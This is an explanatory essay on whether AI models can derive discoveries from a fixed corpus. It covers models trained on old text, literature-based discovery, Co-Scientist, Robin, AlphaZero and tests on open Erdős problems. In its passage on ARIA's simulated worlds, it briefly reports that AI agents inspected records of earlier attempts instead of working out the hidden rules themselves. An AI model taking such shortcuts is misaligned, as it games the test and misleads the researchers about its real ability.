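Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other models. They asked the models to explain and date historical events, and tested them on multiple-choice school science questions.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events before the cutoff explained and dated correctly | Easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
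| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model with 4 billion parameters, got 77.4 per cent of the science questions right. The wording of the questions accounts for some of the difference. When the researchers rewrote a set of common-sense questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from about 36 to 40 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 66 to 54. Talkie has trouble with modern tests for another reason as well. *Chronologic* (2026) found that Talkie's chat version struggled even with fill-in-the-gap questions, apparently because it had too little training in following instructions.

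A model that gets barely half of these science questions right is very unlikely to derive general relativity, even if its corpus contains enough information to do so. Its failure would therefore reveal little about the corpus. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, so later attempts may be more informative.

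### How later text gets in

Results from Levine and colleagues show that models of this kind can contain information from after their cutoff date, although the team describes them as free of contamination by construction. An earlier talkie model with 7 billion parameters gave Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter the training data because old books often have modern introductions or footnotes, and catalogues contain wrong dates. Newer transcription programs, which are built on language models, sometimes insert modern facts into the text they copy.

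Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to how their largest source dated its items. It gave each item one date, which for a journal or an official series could be the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume that discusses the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed the filter. Another series, on American mineral resources, began in 1882 and included text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

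Later knowledge can enter even before training begins, through the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Designers usually build its vocabulary from a large sample of text. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that if the sample is modern, terms that became common later get shorter or more stable encodings. A model meant to stop in 1911 could therefore start with a token for "spacetime". Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their tokeniser from the old text alone.

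The test found little leakage of later information into the training data. Talkie's answers showed some knowledge of only about nine of 1,025 later events, and under the stricter standard the figure for TypewriterLM was about one of 1,168. But the test can't detect leaked information that a model can't recall. TypewriterLM explained and dated only 6.2 per cent of the events that its corpus should cover, so its failure to recall a later event is weak evidence that the corpus doesn't mention it.

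A small amount of later text in the training data could also invalidate a test of discovery. If one token in 100,000 of talkie's corpus came from later text, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about twenty books. A single popular account of relativity among them would spoil a test of whether a model could discover it.

### Hints, modern teachers and modern graders

Even with a perfectly clean corpus, the experimenter's question can contain much of the answer. Einstein had to notice for himself that Mercury's orbit, the equivalence principle and the geometry of curved spaces belonged together. An experimenter can name these three in a question only because the theory already exists. Even in a corpus of only 1,000 facts, naming the right three would supply about 27 bits of information and eliminate nearly all of the model's search.

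Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also let in outside information. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give answers more like the ones Claude preferred. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations with a stronger Claude model. They acknowledge that this process shapes talkie in modern ways, and the smaller version talked in lists afterwards.

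A judge that picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit of information per choice, but training uses many such choices. If a judge that knows modern physics consistently preferred answers that treat time as relative, the model could learn to give them without reading about relativity. Nothing suggests that this happened with talkie. Fine-tuning raised its score on events before 1931 from 2.9 to 34.5 per cent, while its strict score on later events stayed at zero, so fine-tuning seems mostly to have brought out what the model already knew.

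GPT-1900 would be a natural candidate for deriving relativity and quantum theory, which Max Planck began in December 1900. But Luo and colleagues note that its developer fine-tuned it on answers that modern models wrote freely. If it proposed that light comes in packets of energy, nobody could be sure that the idea came from the old books.

TypewriterLM has a stricter procedure. A program rejected any training answer that used words from outside a particular historical passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped to select the answers. After this fine-tuning, TypewriterLM was slightly less helpful than GPT-1900. A judge preferred GPT-1900's answers in 53.5 per cent of comparisons with the better version of TypewriterLM. For a later cutoff, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent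 Language Models* (2025) screens out conversations that depend on knowledge from 2000 onwards. Such screening catches modern facts more easily than modern preferences, because people can express new ideas entirely in old words.

Graders who know about a later discovery can also read it into an answer that doesn't contain it. In 1876 the English mathematician William Clifford suggested in print that matter and its motion are only changes in the curvature of space. A model trained on Victorian text might repeat this, and a modern reader might take it for the core of general relativity. But Clifford had no equation for the idea and no figure for Mercury's orbit. If a grader also picks the most promising of 10,000 answers, that choice alone can add as much as 13 bits of information.

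### What a sound positive result would require

Researchers have tried to test models without limiting their training to old text, by disguising or replacing the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, though a modern model might still recognise them. The British research agency ARIA uses simulated worlds whose hidden rules appear in no textbook. ARIA (2026) found that its AI agents sometimes inspected records of earlier attempts, when these were visible, instead of working out the rules from new experiments. The agents also receive new data from each experiment, so these worlds don't test what follows from a fixed corpus. Wolf suggests using a real discovery too recent for the model to have read about. This would allow tests of much stronger models, although their training data may already include related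 preliminary work.

For a model with a historical cutoff, the researchers should date every volume separately and publish the corpus so that others can search it. It would also help to train a second model on a copy of the corpus with a few paragraphs about the discovery added. If a leak that small produced the same answers, a search that found no large leak would be weak evidence that the first model reached its answers without one.

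Researchers should set the prompt, the number of attempts and the grading rules before they see any answers. They could ask the model for an improved theory of gravity, but they should not mention curved space or say which observations matter. They should either fine-tune only on old text or run the same test before fine-tuning to see whether the idea was already in the model.

For general relativity, the test could require an equation that gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable number. Because that figure is in the corpus, a model might arrange its theory to fit it. The bending of starlight is a harder test, since Einstein's 1911 paper gives 0.83 arcseconds and the finished theory gives about 1.75. Deriving the larger value would go beyond anything in print at the cutoff.

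Even this could be luck if the model proposed hundreds of theories and somebody recognised the right one afterwards. The model should therefore rank its proposals using only the evidence in its corpus. The researchers should also report the wrong theories it ranked highly, and repeat the test on other discoveries chosen in advance.

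## Links between published papers that nobody had read together

In 1986, Don Swanson, an American mathematician and information scientist, searched medical papers for related facts that had never been published together. This was a more direct way to find out what texts imply than training a model on old books.

His first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, he found a few reports that patients with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched papers on these blood properties for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that the patients' platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, tend to clump together, and that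 a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping. The fish oil papers and the Raynaud's papers did not cite each other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might treat Raynaud's.

Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". If A affects B and B affects C, somebody should test whether A affects C. *MKEM*, which describes a program for finding such links, points out that this pattern holds whatever A, B and C mean. A program can therefore search for it without understanding medicine, but for the same reason it will find many useless links.

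Even the fish oil link could easily have failed, because the papers suggested a treatment but did not establish that it would work. Viscous blood may only accompany the attacks rather than help cause them, in which case thinning the blood would do nothing. Fish oil might also thin the blood too little to matter.

In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial in which 32 patients with Raynaud's took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks when the researchers exposed patients to cold, but only in those whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease. This supports Swanson's suggestion for some patients. But the trial was very small, and delaying attacks in a laboratory doesn't show that fish oil would reduce the number of attacks in a normal winter.

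Swanson published a second case in 1988, with 11 separate links between magnesium and migraine. For example, stress is associated with migraines and can lower the body's magnesium. Drugs that block the calcium channels in cells prevent some migraines, and magnesium blocks these channels naturally. Eleven links are more persuasive than one, although anyone who searches a large literature for links between two things will probably find several. Later trials of magnesium for migraine gave mixed results.

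### Searching by program

Programs now look for Swanson's pattern in MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers. In closed discovery, the user names a disease and a possible treatment, and the program looks for links between them. In open discovery, the user names only the disease, and the program has to find the possible treatment as well as the links.

Open discovery is much harder, and Swanson may not have done it. *EpiphaNet* describes him as starting from the disease, but *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* says he did not use open discovery in either case. If he already had fish oil in mind, he had far less to search than a program that starts only from "Raynaud's".

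*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reran the Raynaud's case as open discovery, using only records from before 1986. The study started with the 1,852 concepts that appeared in the same records as Raynaud's and tried two ways of discarding the useless ones. One was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which links are worth following. The other kept only certain kinds of concept. The table shows the results for the better of the study's two ranking rules.

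| Linking concepts kept | Number | Useful | Rank of fish oil among the proposed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,852 | 68 | 128th |
| Those the classifier accepted | 323 | 28 | 105th |
| Those of a suitable kind | 176 | 8 | 96th |
| Those that passed both tests | 47 | 6 | 45th |

The filters raised the share of useful links from 3.7 to 12.8 per cent, but they also removed 62 of the 68 useful ones. A doctor working down the best list would still have had to consider 44 other candidates before reaching fish oil.

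The program in *Extending the mutual information measure* did worse. When it ranked candidates by how many links they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more sophisticated statistical measure ranked them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th.

Developers often judge these programs by whether they can recover Swanson's answers from papers that came out before his. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* does this with fish oil, magnesium, and a link between Alzheimer's disease and the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin. The test resembles the one Hassabis proposed for general relativity, but it is much easier to pass by accident. There are only a few classic cases, and developers, who all know the answers, can easily adjust a program until it ranks fish oil higher.

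The test also counts every candidate ranked above fish oil as a mistake, though some may be good treatments that nobody has tried. It therefore can't show what share of a program's suggestions are correct. A broader test counts how many of the proposed pairs later appear together in a paper, but the paper may report that the treatment failed. Somebody would have to test all of a program's suggestions in order, including the ones that look silly, to measure that share.

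### Patel's question and Gwern's answer

A large language model's training data covers both fish oil and Raynaud's, so the model seems ideally suited to finding such links. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why no model had made a major discovery by connecting facts from its training data. Gwern's 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming* calls this a puzzle, because tens of millions of people had used the models seriously by then, and the models seemed to come close to real insight when given the right hints.

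In the two-hop experiments, models joined two facts far more reliably when both were in the prompt, which may be part of the answer. A user is unlikely to put a paper on fish oil and a paper on Raynaud's syndrome into the same prompt without already suspecting a connection.

Gwern's explanation is that models lack two things that human researchers have. Their parameters don't change while people use them, so they can't learn from their own thoughts. They also work only on the task they are given, whereas people's minds wander, and an idea can surface years after the events that prompted it.

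He proposes a background process to fill this gap. A program draws two items at random from a store of text and gives them to a model, which looks for a connection that isn't obvious. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best results to the store, where it can draw them for later pairs, and the first model may also train on them.

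The program may only need to draw two facts at a time, because it keeps its results. If facts A and B give a useful idea D, the program can later combine D with C instead of drawing A, B and C at once. This fails when three facts are interesting together but no two of them are. Gwern thinks such cases may be too rare to worry about.

The process would be expensive because nearly all pairs are worthless. Gwern guesses, based on the human brain, that daydreaming might multiply costs by at most 20. He also writes that a good solution might cost about a hundred times as much per task, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Neither estimate is based on how often a random pair is useful.

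Suppose the store holds a million papers, and ten of them report that fish oil thins the blood while another ten report that Raynaud's patients have viscous blood. Only 100 of about 500 billion possible pairs would bring the two facts together, so the program would have to examine about 5 billion random pairs, on average, to find one of them. At a tenth of a cent per pair, that would cost $5 million, though the money would also pay for any other connections the program found along the way. Choosing papers on related subjects could reduce the cost, but Gwern suspects that the most distant pairs may be the most valuable.

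The critic is a bigger problem than the cost. Gwern's plan relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, as with laughing at a pun. But nobody can tell whether fish oil will help a patient just by reading, the way they can judge a pun by hearing it. If the critic makes systematic mistakes, the search will tend to find ideas that it wrongly approves, and the program will then build on them. Gwern sees this danger and asks whether some outside authority should review the ideas before the program saves them.

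Goedecke answers Patel differently: he thinks models mainly lack scaffolding, the software around a model that feeds it useful data and acts on what it writes. Gwern's process is a kind of scaffolding, so the two proposals overlap. But Gwern puts more weight on the model learning as it goes, since he thinks frozen parameters alone might explain the lack of discoveries.

### Google's Co-Scientist

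Google's Co-Scientist has some of this scaffolding. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several copies of the Gemini model search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rewrite the best. Unlike Gwern's process, it starts from a specific goal, which removes most of the search.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher ratings the longer it ran, but a language model judged the tournament that produced those ratings. When human experts ranked the answers of four systems to 11 research problems, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Each system would have averaged 2.5 if the experts had had no preference, so the lead was small.

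Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns stretches of bacterial DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one cell to another. These stretches make their own protein shells, but to enter a new cell they also need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages usually infect a narrow range of hosts, so it was unclear how the same DNA had spread to many species of bacteria. José Penadés and other researchers at Imperial College London had worked out the answer but not yet published it. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the shells can use tails from many different phages.

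Much of the answer was already in print. A 2023 paper from Penadés's group had shown that these stretches of DNA take tails from phages, and Co-Scientist can search the web. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from a wider range of phages, which would explain how the DNA spreads. That is a real connection that specialists had taken some time to make. However, the researchers had chosen a question they knew had an answer, and only their experiments had shown which answer was right.

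The drug tests are more useful for judging how many suggestions hold up, because nobody knew the results in advance. The researchers began with 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 best candidates, and the researchers tested them on cells in the laboratory. The researchers also tested three drugs for which the system had found no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and three targets for treating liver scarring.

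| Suggestions | Tested | Active in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs from the 30 best candidates | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

Six successes in 11 is a far higher rate than the lists of linked concepts seem to produce. But experts had picked the candidates, and many substances kill cancer cells in a dish. A fair baseline would be the success rate of drugs that the same experts chose without Co-Scientist, or of drugs picked at random from those that already treat other cancers.

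The three successful leukaemia drugs in the first row were not new ideas either. Doctors had already tried one of them, binimetinib, with limited success on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

The only success in the second row, KIRA6, was newer, although other researchers had already explored its target in leukaemia. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while control cells without the disease needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues describe this 18-fold gap as promising. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to stop them would probably harm healthy cells first.

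*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes describing such results carefully, by saying that the system produced candidates that gained support in laboratory dishes under expert guidance. Gottweis and colleagues themselves warn that this doesn't guarantee success in patients.

### Robin

In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) present a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that also analyses experimental results and then suggests new experiments. They were encouraged by several drugs whose second use took years to find. The cancer drug dabrafenib, for example, protects hearing by the same action that makes it useful against cancer. Researchers understood that action by 2010, but discovered the effect on hearing only ten years later, by testing many drugs.

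The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, the main cause of blindness in developed countries. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to swallow debris, which they do poorly in patients. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 drugs. Scientists tested the five it ranked highest, and one, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more debris.

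This follows Swanson's pattern. One of the papers that Robin found had already reported that Y-27632 helps sluggish cells from human donors swallow debris, and others had linked poor swallowing to the disease. Researchers had proposed drugs of this type for the wet form of macular degeneration, but for other reasons. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed using their effect on swallowing to treat the dry form.

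The laboratory work mostly confirmed the first link, between the drug and swallowing by cells. It used a standard cell line and fluorescent beads, with no animals or patients. The experiments didn't test the harder question of whether better swallowing would save anyone's sight, so the paper's claim to have identified "a novel treatment" is much too strong.

In a second round, the scientists tested ten more drugs. Ripasudil performed best, increasing swallowing 7.5-fold by Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold by a human analysis of the same experiment. It also appeared more effective than Y-27632, but the scientists had used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Japan has approved ripasudil for glaucoma, so doctors already know a good deal about its safety in the eye, and a trial would be easier to arrange than for a new drug.

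Both systems also had a great deal of outside help. Their language models had been trained on far more than the papers they retrieved, and people carried out every experiment. The model that ranked drugs for Robin followed instructions based on experts' choices. Its top ten included about seven of the experts' ten. Matching most of the experts' choices is useful, but it doesn't show that those choices were right.

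### Who found the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in DNA sequences rather than in papers, with only high-level direction from company scientists. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also first came to notice as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

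The scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of the model that can plan and carry out tasks, worked for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems, and chose around 20 for closer study. An agent noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the whole arrangement ART.

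Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude recognised the repeats in that stretch and connected them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. The repeats were already in the database, so in this respect the agents drew a new conclusion from a fixed body of data.

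Part of the first test also needed no new experiment. Anthropic's scientists reexamined measurements from a 2022 study of one of these viruses and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, which the original researchers had not looked for. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and the purpose of the system is unknown.

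A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively for that research and shared drafts of his dissertation with it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thinks information about his work may have reached the model through its training, but he considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove it did.

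NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives some support to its account. It says the search records show Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats. The researchers also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

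This makes it likely that the agent saw the pattern in the data. It is weaker evidence about where the agent's interest came from, because a model trained on Mestre's drafts might also inspect the DNA and find the repeats there. One way to check would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his drafts.

His second explanation is harder to test from outside. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They chose a family of enzymes that had already produced useful tools, and they decided which of Claude's reports to follow up in the laboratory. The full instructions and all the reports Claude filed, including those the scientists rejected, would show how much of the selecting the scientists did.

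## Games and mathematics: growth from rules and a checker

A program that applies the rules can determine who has won a game of chess, or whether one step of a proof follows from the last, without any experiments. It can check millions of attempts, and a learner can train on the results. This is why the largest gains from the least data have come from games and mathematics.

### Go and chess without human games

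In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had first trained on 30 million moves by human experts, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules of Go but no human games. WGBH's *Computer learns to play Go at superhuman levels without human knowledge* (2017) reports that it started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten Lee.

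Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

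Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 short simulations of how the game might continue. These favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions so far, or that earlier simulations have neglected. The program then picks a move, with a preference for those the simulations tried most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

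(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c × (sum of the squared parameters),

where π(a) is the share of the simulations that tried move a. The first term pushes the forecast towards the actual result. The second pushes the network's move probabilities towards the choices that the search arrived at, and the third is weight decay.

The loop works because a search improves on the network's guess. Even with a useless network, a simulation sometimes reaches a position one move from checkmate, and the program can verify the mate using the rules. After enough of these games, the network can identify such positions without a search, so the next search can detect a forced win from further back. As this repeats, the network's evaluations become reliable first near the ends of games, then progressively closer to their beginnings.

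| Game | Games against itself | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised chips produced the games. One chip would have needed about five years for the chess games. Chess programmers also objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory and a fixed minute for each move. In 2018 DeepMind published a rematch of 1,000 games, played under conditions closer to a tournament's, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind had eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far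 longer than three days.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage lay in better selection of which positions to examine. During training, it also discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

### Where the skill came from

The data processing inequality implies that self-play cannot add information about the world. AlphaZero needed none beyond the rules of the game, which already fix the value of every position under best play.

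Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one, two or three counters can take them all. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, and so loses. A player who faces five, six or seven can leave four and win, so a player who faces eight loses. The same reasoning applies to every multiple of four, so the first player should take one counter and leave 20. This strategy follows entirely from the rules, although it isn't written in them.

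Chess programmers have worked backwards in the same way through all endings with up to seven pieces, but they can't do this for the whole game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A machine that worked through a billion per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

AlphaZero trained on at most 2.9 billion chess positions, fewer than one in 10³⁷ of all possible positions. Like the networks that learned modular addition, it had to find patterns that carry over to cases outside its training data. Its evaluations are only approximate and are not guaranteed to be right in a given position.

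A computer could regenerate all 44 million games from the rules, the training program and a list of random numbers, so the games carry no Shannon information about chess that the rules lacked. The usable information did grow, because the trained network can quickly estimate who is likely to win.

The designers did contribute a little. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, ended very long games as draws, and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. They also took most of their settings from AlphaGo Zero. Since nearly the same program mastered three different games, these choices can't have contained much knowledge of any one game.

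Besides a checker, self-play gives the learner an opponent that is always exactly as strong as it is, so even a beginner wins about half of the decisive games and can compare what worked with what didn't. LittleLearner also had its answers marked when it practised Grade 8 mathematics, but it succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from. A beginner at proofs has the same problem, because nearly every random attempt at a theorem fails.

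### Geometry theorems made to order

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, avoided this problem by starting from the premises instead of the theorem. One program drew hundreds of millions of random figures, and another, the deduction engine, applied fixed rules of geometry to derive everything it could about each one. The researchers then traced each conclusion back to the premises it depended on. This gave them about 100 million theorems with complete proofs, though nobody had set out to prove them.

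The hardest step in a school geometry proof is often adding a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. If D is the midpoint of BC, triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C must be equal. A deduction engine can easily check this once someone has drawn D, but it has no way to choose D from the infinitely many points it could add.

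The artificial theorems provided practice at adding points. When a proof used a point that the theorem's statement didn't need, the researchers moved that point from the statement to the answer. About 9 million of the examples included such a step. The researchers trained a small language model on the whole collection, starting from random parameters, and it learned to suggest points to add. When the engine gets stuck, the model suggests a point and the engine tries again.

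AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The average gold medallist would have solved about 26. Trinh and colleagues gave 10 as the previous best score for a program, but other researchers soon showed that the same older method could solve 15. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine could solve 14 without its language model, so the model's suggestions account for 11 of the 25.

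No human proofs went into the training data. People wrote the deduction rules, though, and translated the test problems into the program's restricted language, which can't express every olympiad geometry problem.

Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, against 27 for the first version. At the 2024 contest, it and AlphaProof, which applies a search like AlphaZero's to proofs in algebra and number theory, together reached silver-medal standard. By 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard. These later systems no longer relied on a small corpus. AlphaProof, for example, began as a language model trained on a large body of text, and practised on millions of problems that another model had translated from problems written by people.

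### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies self-play to a language model, with a computer that runs programs as the checker. The model writes a short program and an input for it. The computer accepts them as a task only if the program runs, contains nothing unsafe and gives the same output each time.

Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. In one kind of task, the model has to predict the program's output for the list 1, 4, 2, which is 14. In a second, it receives the output 14 and has to find an input that produces it, such as any list that adds up to 7. In a third, it receives several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program. The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for setting them. The reward for setting a task is highest when the model solves it only occasionally and zero when it always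 or never solves it, so the difficulty rises with the model's ability, as it does in a game against an equal.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of about 5 points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests. Averaged across both kinds of test, the versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which started much weaker, gained only 3.2.

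The "zero" in the name means that the model practised on no problem sets written by people. It had already trained on trillions of tokens of text and code. All its practice was in programming, but its largest gain was in mathematics, so the practice probably worked mostly by bringing out mathematics it had already learned. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a related Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 29 points with correct rewards and by 21 points with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the 21-point gain can't have come from the checker.

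Researchers at Meta later applied the method to real software. One copy of a model plants a bug in a working program, another tries to repair it, and the program's own tests check whether the repair succeeded. The model's score rose by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real projects. It scored higher than the same model trained on bug descriptions written by people. Here too, the model was already capable before this training, and human programmers had written the software.

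### Open problems

Mathematicians now have a checker nearly as strict as the rules of chess. In the programming language Lean, they can write out a proof in full, and a small piece of code called the kernel can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

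A proof can be correct without being new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, had missed.

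Bloom has since helped build a stricter test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, took 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026 and stated each one in Lean. A system gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. According to the research group Epoch AI's page about the test, also titled *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the training data of every model tested ended before anybody had solved any of the problems.

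This comes close to an experiment on a fixed corpus, though an enormous one. A model can build a proof only from its training data, the library, and the results of Lean's checks on its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems in the first round, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

By 29 October, others had brought the total to 17, largely because of a single release from OpenAI. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts from a model it has not released, in 372 groups of related results. It posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's service for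 hard questions. If failed attempts took about as much computation and that average leaves them out, the total computation per success would be about eleven times higher.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

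Infobae adds that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. People must check the others, and they have already found the work difficult. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

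One of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the much stronger claim that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. If that proof is correct, the 7/8 claim is also true, whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

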